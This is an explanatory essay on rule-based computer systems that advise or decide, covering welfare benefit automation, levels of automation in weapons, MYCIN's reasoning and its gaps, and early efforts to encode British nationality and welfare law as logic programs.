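# Letting rule-based computer systems decide: from advice to automated decisions in welfare and the military

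## What does it mean to let a rule-based system decide?

A rule-based system is a computer program that produces its output by applying if-then rules written by people. Early systems gave advice. For example, MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, suggested antibiotics to doctors, who could accept or reject the suggestion. Many later systems act without waiting for a person's approval. Welfare agencies use them to decide who receives a benefit and who owes money back, and armed forces use them to identify and fire at incoming missiles.

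An invented example shows what changes when a system decides a claim instead of advising on it. Ana Keller, an office cleaner, applies for income support, which has a legal income limit of 1,200 euros a month. Her bank statement for March shows deposits of 1,500 euros, but 400 euros of that is her brother repaying a loan she made him, so her income is 1,100 euros.

In one office, an official reads the file, wonders about the 400 euros, telephones Keller and grants the claim. In another, a program reads the statement first and recommends that the official refuse the claim because Keller's income is over the ceiling. The official can accept the recommendation or telephone Keller. If she is off sick that week, the claim waits. In a third office, the program reads the statement overnight and sends a refusal letter in the morning without waiting for an official. An official there can still reopen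 the case, but only if Keller complains or someone happens to look at it.

All three offices apply the same law, and the programs in the second and third could be identical line by line.

### Rules, facts and where the rules come from

*An Overview of Expert Systems* (Gevarter, 1982), a survey for NASA, describes the standard design of an expert system, a program meant to match a specialist's judgment. A knowledge base holds the rules, and a working memory holds the facts of the case. An inference engine selects the rules whose "if" side matches those facts and applies them. For Keller, the facts are a name, a month and a sum of money, and the rule is "if monthly income exceeds 1,200, refuse." The engine finds 1,500 in the income field, applies the rule and outputs a refusal.

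Such systems can usually produce a rule trace, a record of which rules fired and in what order, as an explanation. Keller's trace would show the income rule firing on a figure of 1,500 but would not show the loan, because nobody gave the program a place to record one.

The textbook design separates the rules from the code that applies them, so a programmer can ideally change the system just by adding or removing rules. Benefits software written in ordinary code may mix the two, which makes it harder to change, but it still runs on rules that people wrote and raises the same problems.

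Some of those rules come straight from a statute. If the legislature has set a ceiling of 1,200 euros, the programmer who enters it is copying a choice already made by a body with the authority to make it. Frota (2026), in *Social Protection Rights in the Age of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, describes the calculators on Portugal's social security website, which use the same legal formula as the administration and so let people work out in advance what the state owes them.

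Other rules come from what an expert knows. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that usually, but not always, gives a good answer. Gevarter quotes the expert-systems pioneer Edward Feigenbaum, who distinguished the openly shared facts of a field from its heuristics, "mostly private, little-discussed rules of good judgment". Builders typically learned these rules by interviewing experts for weeks or months. An experienced fraud investigator might tell them that a claimant with three addresses in one year deserves a second look. She also knows when to ignore that rule, but she may never mention the exceptions in the interview.

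Other rules are administrative shortcuts that nobody would defend as law or as expertise. Suppose the agency's bank feed lists deposits without their purpose, so someone writes a rule that counts every deposit as income. Keller's claim failed because of this rule, even though the ceiling and the arithmetic were right. Australia's Robodebt scheme also used a shortcut, calculating welfare debts by averaging people's yearly income.

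All of these rules look alike inside the program, and the inference engine applies each with the same force. This is fairly harmless for a statutory ceiling, but it can completely change the character of a heuristic. Suppose the investigator's address rule is right 95 times in 100. That is excellent for deciding when to open a file, but if the program automatically refuses all 10,000 claimants who trigger the rule, it wrongly turns away 500 of them.

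### How learned models differ

To build a learned model, developers collect past cases and their outcomes. A training procedure then adjusts the model's numbers until its output fits those outcomes, so nobody writes the rules by hand. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) call a system "hand-coded" only if people write its rules rather than deriving them from data. One of their examples of a system that is not hand-coded is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county uses to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. Its weights come from historical records, but experts can still read them, which they cannot usefully do with the weights of a deep neural network.

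The difference between hand-coded and learned systems matters most after a mistake. Rystrøm and colleagues cite the benefits platforms of Florida, Texas and California as hand-coded systems whose failures typically came from wrongly coded rules or from software that distorted policy. In principle, an auditor can find the faulty line of code and ask who added it. A learned model may have no such line, so a critic has to challenge its training data or error rates. Frota argues from the claimant's side that people need different ways to contest a legal formula, a statistical score and a machine-learning model because each fails differently.

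Written rules can be hard to understand, because thousands of them can interact in ways that no one person can follow. Even a readable rule can do harm that isn't apparent from its wording. Rystrøm and colleagues imagine a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment. The rule mentions neither sex nor children, yet it may shut out women who took maternity leave.

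Rules and learned models are also used together, as when a model produces a risk score and a hand-written rule triggers an investigation of everybody above a threshold. Scholars disagree about whether rule-based systems on their own count as artificial intelligence. That dispute would have seemed odd in 1982, when Gevarter called expert systems probably the "hottest" topic in the field.

### Advising and deciding

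Keller's second and third offices differ in what happens if nobody acts. An advisory system's output has no effect until a person adopts it, while a deciding system's output takes effect unless someone stops or reverses it. This distinction doesn't depend on how sophisticated the program is or whether a person is present.

Both advisory and deciding systems can come with an override, which is a person's power to replace the system's output with a different one. An official who doubts an advisory system need only decline to follow it, but overriding a deciding system requires the official to notice the case, form a view and act, sometimes before a deadline.

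An override also differs from discretion, which is an official's legal freedom to choose between outcomes based on the individual case. An official may have a button that changes the result but be forbidden by the manual to press it, or she may have full legal discretion but no field on her screen for the reason she wants to give. Rystrøm and colleagues describe a general shift of discretion from the officials who handle cases to the software. In Keller's third office, whoever chose to count deposits as income still exercised judgment, perhaps years earlier and without any particular claimant in mind.

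Even when a system only advises, people may rely on it too much. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output, or to rely on its lack of output, despite other available evidence. For example, an official may take the absence of a warning as proof that nothing is wrong. If the bias is strong enough, a system that is officially advisory makes the decisions in practice.

### The levels of automation

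Engineers have long treated automation as a matter of degree. Most cite a scale that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remote-controlled underwater vehicles. An operator on the surface who steers a mechanical arm on the seabed can hand some of the work to a computer, and the scale describes how much. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, later developed the idea into a general framework. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, reads the scale as chiefly about the authority to make the final decision. The first two columns below paraphrase her list of levels, and the last column shows what happens if the human does nothing.

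| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The action goes ahead when time runs out |
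| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The action stands |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The action stands |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it | The action stands |
| 10 | Does everything and ignores the person | The action stands |

The step from level 5 to level 6 is by far the largest. Up to level 5 the system is advisory in the sense given above, and from level 6 it decides. Keller's first office is at level 1 and her second is at level 4. The third, where an official learns of the refusal only by looking it up, is at level 8.

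Two popular phrases fit onto the same scale. "Human in the loop" means that nothing happens until a person approves it (level 5) or takes the action herself (levels 2 to 4). "Human on the loop" means that the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene (level 6, and level 7 if there is still time to stop or undo the action). By level 8, the person may not know that there is anything to stop. Everyday usage is looser. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, reports only that "in the loop" generally conveys some direct human involvement and "on the loop" some oversight of an otherwise automated process.

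Definitions of autonomous weapons differ in how they treat weapons that an operator can override. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) distinguishes weapons that fire only on a human command, weapons that select targets and fire while supervised by an operator who can override them, and weapons that do so with no human input. It counts a supervised weapon as fully autonomous only when the supervision is so limited that it hardly exists. The Pentagon's 2023 directive, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), calls a weapon autonomous if it, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This expressly includes weapons that an operator can override.

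An organisation can change the level of automation without changing the software, because the level describes the whole arrangement. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. The drone can carry out an entire mission alone, and the company has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. Yet according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, the operator must make the final decision on each target, which puts a person in the loop. A change of standing orders could move the drone from level 5 to level 6. A benefits office makes the same kind of change when it stops requiring a signature.

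Cummings reports the criticism that the scale divides tasks between human and computer and leaves little room for the two to work together, and she adds that its makers never meant it as a rigid design rule. A single number also may not show which part of a decision is automated. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore distinguish four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Keller's case shows why this distinction is needed, because the program's error was in the analysis, where it classed a loan repayment as income. A conscientious official at level 5 has full control of the choice, but if she sees only the line "income 1,500, ceiling 1,200", with no control over the income figure, she will approve the refusal.

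### Consequential decisions, slow and fast

Many rule-based decisions are trivial, such as when a thermostat switches on the heating. A decision is consequential when it changes what a person is legally entitled to or owes, when it can take away someone's livelihood or life, or when it is hard to reverse. Benefit decisions often meet all three conditions. The European Union classes AI systems that assess eligibility for public assistance as high-risk. Frota attributes this to the systems' impact on people's livelihoods, claimants' dependence on the authority, and the difficulty of contesting the result.

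A real case similar to Keller's occurred in Serbia. Frota reports that the country's Social Card registry, launched in 2022, cut an estimated 22,000 to 27,000 people off from welfare, many of them Roma or people with disabilities. The data were often outdated or misclassified, and in one case a funeral donation was recorded as income. The system's design also limited social workers' freedom to visit households and check, so the people best placed to spot such errors had less power to correct them. A refusal like this can formally be reversed, but people still have to pay rent in the meantime.

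Automated decisions in air defence have the same structure as those in welfare. The roboticist Noel Sharkey told Human Rights Watch that for a military robot, to "think" means to process if-then commands. People write those commands long before the event, the system encounters a case they did not foresee, and the output takes effect unless somebody steps in. The Patriot, an American missile system that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, encountered such cases over Iraq. Air defence leaves less time to step in, however, and waiting for approval of each shot could defeat the purpose. An earlier version of the Department of Defense's autonomy directive allowed human-supervised weapons to select and engage targets in order to intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks" on manned bases and vehicles, but never to select human beings as targets.

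A welfare agency has weeks to supervise a decision where a missile crew has seconds, but the number of cases removes much of that advantage. An official who must check 600 letters in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each. Slow systems also carry a separate danger, because the same faulty rule can produce refusals for months before anyone connects them, whereas people notice a missile error immediately, though too late to reverse it.

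In both welfare and the military, someone should be accountable for each decision, which means that an identifiable person or body must explain it, correct it and bear the consequences. Placing a human in or on the loop is not enough to ensure this. Frota warns that a caseworker who is technically in the loop may lack the authority, time, information or incentive to challenge the recommendation, and that oversight then becomes a rubber stamp. Fourteen years earlier, Human Rights Watch quoted Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured lethal autonomous robots with a human override. He thought the override would be worthless if the operator merely approved each engagement, and he also called such an operator a rubber stamp.

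## How does a rule-based system reach its answer, and what does it not know?

MYCIN is one of the best-documented early rule-based systems, largely because the Stanford researchers who built it in the 1970s also published a long account of what it couldn't do. It dealt with serious infections, mainly of the blood and of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord (meningitis). A doctor typed answers to 50 or 60 questions about a patient, and the program then listed the bacteria that treatment should cover and recommended drugs. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of the team's book on MYCIN, reports that the knowledge base held 450 rules and about 1,000 further facts in tables, and that the list of possible causes had 120 organisms.

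### From a goal to a question

William Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 article, asks what these rules contain and what their authors left out. He had joined the project in 1975, and his main specimen is Rule 543. It concerns corticosteroids, drugs that damp down the immune system. In simplified English it runs:

If

1. the patient has meningitis that needs treatment,
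2. the evidence about its cause is only circumstantial (no laboratory result has identified the organism),
3. the meningitis is bacterial, and
4. the patient is taking corticosteroids,

then the cause may be *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1).

The numbers are certainty factors, the rule author's rating of how strongly the conditions support each conclusion.

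MYCIN's inference engine applies such rules by backward chaining. It starts with a goal, finds the rules whose "then" side concerns that goal, and makes each unsettled condition in those rules a new goal. When no rule can settle a condition, it prompts the doctor for the answer.

In one of Clancey's sample consultations, the goal is to find the organisms causing a patient's meningitis, and the engine has reached Rule 543. Earlier steps have settled the rule's first three conditions. The fourth depends on whether the patient, J. Smith, has received corticosteroids. Under Rule 395, a patient who is not immunosuppressed has not received them. Under Rule 343, a patient who is not a "compromised host" (someone whose defences against infection are down) is not immunosuppressed. Question 23 on the doctor's screen is therefore whether J. Smith is a compromised host. The doctor types "no", and the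 engine infers that J. Smith is not immunosuppressed and so has not received corticosteroids. Rule 543 fails on its fourth condition.

The program hasn't asked the doctor about steroids, but the two linking rules carry a certainty of 1.0. If the doctor has forgotten a steroid prescription and types "no" to the general question, the program concludes with complete certainty that the prescription doesn't exist. The shortcut saves questions, and it works as long as the person answering the general question has considered the specific ones.

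### Adding up the evidence

Suppose instead that J. Smith does take corticosteroids. Rule 543 fires and gives *E. coli* a factor of 0.4. A second rule, invented for this example, gives *E. coli* 0.5 if a meningitis patient has just had a bladder operation, which J. Smith has. When two factors *a* and *b* both favour a conclusion, MYCIN combines them as

*a* + *b*(1 − *a*) = 0.4 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.7.

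The steroid rule gives a certainty of 0.4, and the operation rule adds half of the remaining 0.6, for a total of 0.7. The order of the rules does not affect the total, which can approach 1 but never exceed it.

It would be natural to read 0.7 as a 70 per cent chance of *E. coli*, but that is wrong. The team began with probability theory and, as *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* recounts, gradually gave up a purely probabilistic reading. On such a reading, a factor would measure how much of the remaining doubt the evidence removes:

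(P(*h* given *e*) − P(*h*)) / (1 − P(*h*)),

where *h* is the hypothesis and *e* the evidence. A factor of 0.4 would then lift a hypothesis from a probability of 0.2 to one of 0.52. But the doctors who supplied the numbers were also thinking about what happens to a patient if nobody treats the organism. The builders concluded in *Major Lessons from This Work* that the factors are better understood as measures of how important it is to act on a conclusion. A rare but deadly organism can therefore outscore a likelier and milder one. That may be the right advice, but a doctor who sees only the total can't tell how much of it is likelihood and how much is somebody's judgment about risk.

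MYCIN's arithmetic can also count the same evidence twice. Another rule gives *E. coli* 0.75 when the patient's white blood cell count is very low. Steroids and a low white count both point to *E. coli* for the same reason: the patient's defences are weakened, so bacteria already living in the body can cause an infection. A doctor might therefore let the second finding add only a little to the first, but MYCIN treats them as separate evidence and arrives at 0.85. The builders acknowledged that nothing inside the system prevented such double counting, so the people writing the rules had to look for overlaps themselves. Many pieces of weak evidence can also add up to near certainty, as when twenty rules with a factor of 0.2 each bring a conclusion to 0.99.

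To save doctors from answering pointless questions, the engine abandons a rule once it finds that one of its conditions has support of 0.2 or less. The team picked that threshold arbitrarily, but the rule authors then began to set factors with it in mind, so a measure meant to save time also affected the medical content of the rules. Two rules that each gave *Streptococcus* 0.1, for example, would together reach 0.19, just under the threshold, and leave it off the list.

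*Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* later showed that the original definition of the factors was inconsistent with the functions MYCIN used to combine them. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Edward Shortliffe, one of the two people who had devised the factors, and Heckerman recommended a successor with a firm basis in probability theory. The flaws seem to have done limited damage in MYCIN itself, because the program only had to sort organisms into rough groups. The team found that experts needed no more than four or five grades of strength, and that rule authors could stop worrying about whether a factor should be 0.7 or 0.8.

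### What the rule trace can answer

MYCIN's builders assumed from the start that doctors wouldn't consult a program whose reasoning they couldn't examine, and a survey of doctors confirmed this. A doctor who prescribes a drug without understanding why may be legally negligent, and professional pride mattered too. So the builders had MYCIN explain its reasoning using a record of the rules it had applied.

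*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how the program builds a "history tree" during a consultation. Each node is a goal, stored with the rules the program tried, whether each one succeeded and, if not, which condition failed. A doctor who doesn't see the point of a question can type WHY, and the program displays the rule that depends on the answer and the goal that the rule serves. For example, typing WHY three times at question 23 displays Rule 343, then Rule 395, then Rule 543. The command HOW works in the other direction, tracing an established fact back to whatever established it, which is sometimes an answer the doctor typed earlier.

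The doctor can also ask questions at the end. If she asks whether steroids played any part, the program reports that Rule 543 could have used them, but that Rule 395 had already made its fourth condition false. One more request takes her back to question 23. In the case of the forgotten prescription, she could find the mistake this way in a minute.

She may instead want to know why steroids would make anybody think of *E. coli*. Steroids weaken the immune response and leave the patient open to bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body. MYCIN can't give that answer, because nobody put it in. Clancey explains that the program treats every WHY as asking only which rule contains the current goal and what that rule concludes about. Randall Davis, who developed the facility, had pointed out that it had no material for answering the question in any other sense.

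A rule trace can thus show that the program followed its rules, and which ones, but not whether those rules are right. It does not help someone who doubts a rule, as Ana Keller had good reason to doubt the one that counted every deposit as income.

### What the rules leave out

Clancey found these gaps when he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules, through a tutoring system called GUIDON. The rules were not good enough to learn from, although he had assumed that rules good enough to treat patients would be.

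One rule bars the antibiotic tetracycline for patients under eight (under seven in some versions). In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalls writing an essay in his first months on the project about why such a simple rule was so hard to understand. He knew what every word meant but couldn't see why the rule was correct. The rule exists because tetracycline binds to growing bones and teeth (a process called chelation) and permanently discolours the teeth, which people dislike. Because the rule states neither the chemical fact nor the social preference behind it, a program can apply it perfectly without any representation of teeth.

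The order of the conditions within a rule can also reflect knowledge that the rule doesn't state. Rule 535 links alcoholism to meningitis caused by *Diplococcus*, and it checks that the patient is over 17 just before it checks for alcoholism. The rule's author put the age condition there so that the program wouldn't ask whether a small child drinks, not because age is evidence for *Diplococcus*. The engine treats both conditions the same way, checking them from top to bottom.

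This caused problems for GUIDON as well. *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* (Clancey, 1986) describes a session in which a student suggested that the bacterium *Neisseria* might be the cause and gave the patient's age, 34, as the reason. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for this, even though MYCIN had a rule connecting *Neisseria* with patients between 15 and 55. MYCIN had not yet drawn a conclusion from that rule because other conditions in it were still open, and nothing in the rule marked age as the key condition. The tutor therefore could not recognize that the student's guess was sensible.

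The order of conditions in its rules made MYCIN move from the general to the particular. It established that there was an infection, then that it was meningitis, then that it was bacterial, and only then tried to identify the organism. This is a reasonable diagnostic strategy, but it was not explicit in any rule, so Clancey had to reconstruct it by drawing the goals as a tree.

When several rules bear on the same goal, the engine tries them in numerical order, which is the order in which people typed them in. Clancey (1982), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, calls this order "fixed, but completely arbitrary". In one consultation the program's questions covered brain surgery, crowded housing, alcoholism, infection caught in hospital, two throat and ear conditions, removal of the spleen, and burns. The questions on alcohol and the spleen both concerned *Diplococcus*, but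 three others came between them. A doctor watching the screen might well assume that some line of thought connected these questions. There often was an unwritten reason for the order within a rule, but there was none for the order of the rules, and the trace doesn't show the doctor which kind of order is which.

According to MYCIN's builders, a rule could express a definition, a causal claim, a statistical correlation, clinical experience or even a local coincidence, such as left-handed patients at one hospital having had more *E. coli* infections. All of these took the same form. Although the program reasoned about *E. coli* in dozens of ways, Clancey found that its knowledge base did not include the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

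### Three senses of "without awareness"

Saying that MYCIN worked without awareness of what it was doing can mean three things. It can mean that the program had no access to the reasons for its rules, that it could not detect when a case lay outside anything the rule's author had in mind, or that it had no conscious experience.

The tetracycline rule shows why it matters when a system lacks the reasons for its rules. Clancey imagines a young patient with an infection that may be fatal. A doctor who knows that the rule exists to protect teeth can deliberately break it and accept the stains to treat the infection. MYCIN can't make that choice because it contains nothing about teeth to weigh against the child's life. Rules taken from statutes have the same gap whenever the drafters knew a provision's purpose but the rules don't include it.

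Even if a program contained excellent reasons for its rules, it could still apply them to cases its builders hadn't foreseen. John McCarthy (1996), one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, writes that if MYCIN is told a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the course ended, because the urgent task is to treat the diarrhoea. McCarthy also mischievously entered a sample of amniotic fluid, which surrounds a baby in the womb, for a male patient, and MYCIN accepted it. The program did have a rule that male patients are not pregnant, but its builders had added the rule to spare men unnecessary questions, and it didn't catch the absurd sample.

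The program gave no error message or low certainty factor to warn the user in either case. By the program's own criteria, the cholera consultation was a success. Similarly, a Patriot missile battery in the 1991 Gulf War kept running after its clock had drifted too far for it to track its targets.

McCarthy adds that a doctor reading the cholera advice would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea and look elsewhere for how to do it. The main safeguard in an advisory system is that the doctor supplies the missing knowledge, often without noticing. If the same program sent its prescriptions straight to the pharmacy, the patient would get tetracycline but no treatment for the diarrhoea.

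Conscious experience doesn't explain the mistakes in any of these examples. If MYCIN had feelings but the same 450 rules, it would still withhold tetracycline from the dying child. A program without feelings could make the exception if it had a usable account of teeth, infections and their relative importance. What a program can represent and check determines its mistakes, so only the first two senses matter for explaining them. Somebody may still hold that no being without feelings should decide who lives or who gets paid. That is a serious moral view, but it would apply equally to a machine that never made an error.

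### Do people know their reasons?

Clancey's own evidence weakens the contrast with human experts. When he and his colleagues asked doctors to justify rules that they believed and followed, the doctors very often couldn't. Others answered so slowly and tentatively that they were plainly not reporting steps they had consciously taken. Generations of medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Research has discredited that explanation, but it helps people remember the rule, which is correct.

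Following rules without the reasons behind them also seems to do little harm on ordinary cases. In the team's third evaluation, specialists from outside Stanford rated treatment recommendations from MYCIN, Stanford faculty members, junior hospital doctors and students for a set of randomly selected hard cases. *Major Lessons from This Work* reports that the specialists disagreed with MYCIN no more often than they did with Stanford's own infectious disease experts. That is a strong result for a program that contains no account of what a bacterium is. But the cases were infections of the kind MYCIN was built for, so the test doesn't show how it would handle others, such as cholera. MYCIN was also never used on hospital wards. The team had planned to try it there but stopped work on its infectious disease knowledge in 1978, and the computers it needed were too expensive for hospitals anyway.

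MYCIN had only its rules, whereas people can look for a reason when they need one. Clancey gives the example of a doctor who finds a mouth bacterium in a patient's heart. She doesn't normally need to think about how bacteria travel through the body, but this finding is odd, so she asks how the organism got there and whether the patient has had dental work recently. If her memory fails, she can open a textbook or call a colleague.

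People can also use general knowledge to explain an unusual case. Some years before Clancey wrote, a fungal meningitis usually caught in the San Joaquin Valley appeared in San Francisco Bay Area patients who hadn't been there. According to newspaper reports, freak winds had carried the fungus to the coast. A rule that required travel to the valley would have excluded these patients. Someone who understood that infection requires contact with the organism, which usually, but not always, means a trip to the valley, could make sense of the cases.

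These examples are well chosen, but Clancey didn't count how many doctors would have broken the tetracycline rule or suspected the wind, and some surely would not have. A tired doctor or a benefits official working from a manual may apply a rule as blindly as any program. The examples support the more modest claim that a person who follows a rule without thinking of its reason can still notice an odd case and start looking for the reason, while MYCIN could do neither. They don't show how often people do this at work, with people waiting and a recommendation already on the screen.

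### Attempts to put the reasons back

Researchers tried several ways of supplying what the rules lacked. Davis wrote meta-rules, which are rules about the use of other rules. One of them, for patients with a pelvic abscess, suggests trying the rules that mention one family of bacteria before those that mention another. This lets a programmer state the order explicitly instead of leaving it implicit in the sequence of conditions. Like the tetracycline rule, though, the meta-rule omits its reason, which is that the first family is the more common cause and common causes should come first. The team also found little use for meta-rules in practice, because MYCIN tried every relevant rule anyway.

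William Swartout's XPLAIN, developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was designed to supply the missing justifications. Swartout gave XPLAIN a model of the medical facts and a set of general principles for treatment. XPLAIN generated the advice-giving program from these and recorded how it did so. He tested it with a program that advised on doses of the heart drug digitalis. If a user asked why the program needed the patient's calcium level, XPLAIN could trace the record back to the causal connection between calcium, digitalis and dangerous heart rhythms. This restored the kind of reason missing from the tetracycline example, at least where someone had entered it in the model.

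Clancey tried something similar on a small scale, with a program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the general course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site and multiplies. For the alcoholism rule, it explained that alcoholics may breathe in secretions from the mouth and throat, which carry organisms to the lungs, and that they have weaker defences. The reader still had to know how the organism gets from the lungs to the brain. Any such explanation has to stop somewhere, and a full account of the tetracycline rule would soon require the theory of chemical bonds.

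Clancey's larger project, NEOMYCIN, rebuilt MYCIN around the diagnostic strategy it lacked. He and a colleague recorded Tim Beckett, a doctor known at Stanford as a good teacher, while he taught students to diagnose. Beckett's advice often had no medical content, such as to ask a general question early and to consider the serious possibilities before narrowing down. NEOMYCIN turns such advice into about 75 meta-rules that mention no disease or drug. One rule is to pursue any unusual causes of the disease under consideration, which the engine looks up in a separate store of medical facts. Unlike MYCIN, NEOMYCIN can explain to a doctor that it is asking about seizures to test the hypothesis of meningitis.

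NEOMYCIN restored strategy, along with the categories that strategy needs, such as common and serious causes. It deliberately left out the justifications. Clancey writes that he steered his interviews with doctors away from the "bottomless pit of support explanations". A student could have learned from NEOMYCIN when to think about reasons for withholding a drug, but not why tetracycline is bad for children. The work was also slow. Clancey's team needed many hours with the people who wrote the original rules just to work out what the rules were for, and this was possible only because those people were still available.

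None of these repairs was mainly meant to help a program detect cases it wasn't made for. The closest idea came out of the work on NEOMYCIN. Clancey argued that a diagnosis should be a causal account connecting the disease to every abnormal finding, and he was astonished that hundreds of expert systems printed the name of a disorder without checking whether it explained all the symptoms. A program that did check would at least detect unexplained symptoms, which are often the first sign that a case is unusual. The check would not help McCarthy's cholera patient, whose diagnosis was correct.

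By 1993 Clancey had come to doubt that adding more explicit knowledge was straightforwardly an improvement. His *Notes* uses the example of the advice to ask general questions before specific ones. Suppose a programmer replaces this advice with the conditions that justify it, namely that the doctor is in a hurry and the specific finding is rare. The program then needs information on how rare the finding is and whether the doctor is in a hurry today, and it no longer applies the advice in other situations where it would have helped. Adding an exception to the tetracycline rule causes the same difficulty. If a programmer adds "unless the infection is life-threatening and no other drug will work", the dying child gets the medicine, but the program now needs two more facts about every young patient, and the exception covers only the emergency its author thought of.

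## What goes wrong when a law is turned into computer rules?

A statute should be easier to program than a doctor's expertise, because the legislature has already published the rule and its exceptions, while doctors often never put their exceptions into words. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) argued that a programmer who starts from legislation avoids almost all the work of extracting knowledge from an expert. They tried this at Imperial College London on the British Nationality Act 1981, which defines who is a British citizen. In July and August 1983, Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the act's 73 pages without a lawyer's help. The team estimated that the complete act would take about 500 rules.

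The rules are written in the form of logic behind the programming language Prolog. The programmer states which conclusions follow from which conditions, and the system works backwards from a question to the facts needed to answer it, much as MYCIN did.

### One section of the British Nationality Act

Section 1(1) concerns people born in the United Kingdom after the act came into force. They are British citizens if, at the time of birth, their father or mother is a British citizen or settled in the country. In simplified English, the first version of the rule runs:

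A person is a British citizen if

1. the person was born in the United Kingdom,
2. the date of birth is on or after the day the act came into force, and
3. on that date the person had a parent who was a British citizen or settled in the United Kingdom.

In the team's sample session, a user wants to know whether a boy called Peter was a citizen on 16 January 1984. The program asks when and where Peter was born and who his father is. It then asks about the father, William, including whether somebody found him abandoned as a baby. It concludes that Peter is a citizen under section 1(1) and can list the rules it used.

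Anyone can compare this rule with the statute, but the team had to change it to accommodate the rest of the act. Section 1(3) gives some children a right to register if they are not citizens under the earlier subsections, so the program has to record how and when each person became a citizen. Section 48 deals with children born after a parent's death. Under section 50(9) a man is the father only of his legitimate children, and under section 47 his later marriage to the mother can make a child legitimate, so under the act a man can become a child's father years after the birth. The team had to replace "parent" with "parent on a given date" and revise every rule that mentioned a parent. Once there were hundreds of rules, it was largely a matter of luck whether such a change was easy.

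Abandoned babies caused a subtler problem. Section 1(2) presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom was born there to a qualifying parent, unless somebody shows the contrary. Prolog treats a statement as false if it can't prove it, a convention called negation as failure. If nobody knows who the parents are, the program fails to prove that either of them qualifies and concludes that neither does. It then treats this conclusion as proof of the contrary and denies the baby citizenship, the opposite of the act's intended result. The team changed the program to drop the presumption about the parents only if both were known and the user confirmed that neither qualified.

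When a field in a benefits database is empty, the programmer has to decide how the program handles the missing information. If no document shows that a claimant is disabled, the program can treat her as not disabled or ask her, and the statute may not specify which.

The act does not define some of its terms, such as "good character" and "reasonable excuse". For these, the team had the program give conditional answers, such as "Peter is a citizen if he is of good character". They handled official discretion in a similar way. Section 3(4) allows the Secretary of State, in special circumstances, to read a period of twelve months as six years. The team wrote one rule for the ordinary case and another that applies only if the Secretary of State decides that it should. The program does not define special circumstances, so the Secretary of State keeps this discretion as long as the program waits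 for that decision.

Writing the rules out also exposed gaps in the law. The act makes no provision for an abandoned child whose parents turn up later and do not qualify. After a demonstration, Home Office officials who had worked on the act could see a use for the program in drafting. Sergot and colleagues never meant it to become a working system and stressed that applying rules mechanically is a much smaller task than simulating legal reasoning.

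### Six hundred pages of welfare law

The Nationality Act is unusually self-contained. *Logic Programming for Large Scale Applications in Law*, by Bench-Capon, Robinson and colleagues, describes a harder test that began in April 1986, using the law on supplementary benefit. This was then the British payment of last resort for people whose resources didn't cover their needs, and its act and ten sets of regulations filled some 600 pages. The work was linked to the DHSS Demonstrator, a government-funded project to build support systems for claimants and for clerks at the Department of Health and Social Security.

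Two people with no previous experience wrote a first version in about two months. It dealt only with who is entitled to benefit, which takes up about 120 of the 600 pages. It had about 450 clauses of code, and the team estimated that it covered 90 per cent of that part. But the team called such figures largely meaningless, because the problems it had skipped might take much longer to solve.

One problem the team did tackle was the meaning of full-time work. A regulation counted claimants as being in full-time work if they worked at least 35 hours a week, with exceptions, including one for a self-employed person "working within the meaning of" that provision. On a literal reading, a claimant is in full-time work only if the exception doesn't apply, and the exception applies only if the claimant is in full-time work. A program that follows this reading loops forever. The team could remove the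 loop by logic alone, but then nobody could ever satisfy the exception. Here the phrase presumably referred to the 35-hour test without its exceptions, but elsewhere it seemed to mean the whole provision, so the programmers had to give the same words two definitions. They couldn't guarantee that they had found every problem of this kind.

Clerks had no legal training and relied on an official handbook, the S-Manual, instead of working directly from the 600 pages of legislation. The manual was about as long as the legislation, but it sometimes replaced the law's terms with simpler tests. For example, the regulations excused claimants from being available for work if they regularly cared for a "severely disabled" person. The manual reduced this to whether the disabled person was entitled to Attendance Allowance or met the criteria for a related payment. A clerk or a program can answer that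 question quickly, but it is an administrator's interpretation of the law. The department also updated the manual separately from the legislation, so the two did not necessarily agree. The partners building the clerks' system still took the manual as their starting point, which meant that a program could follow the manual perfectly and still depart from the statute.

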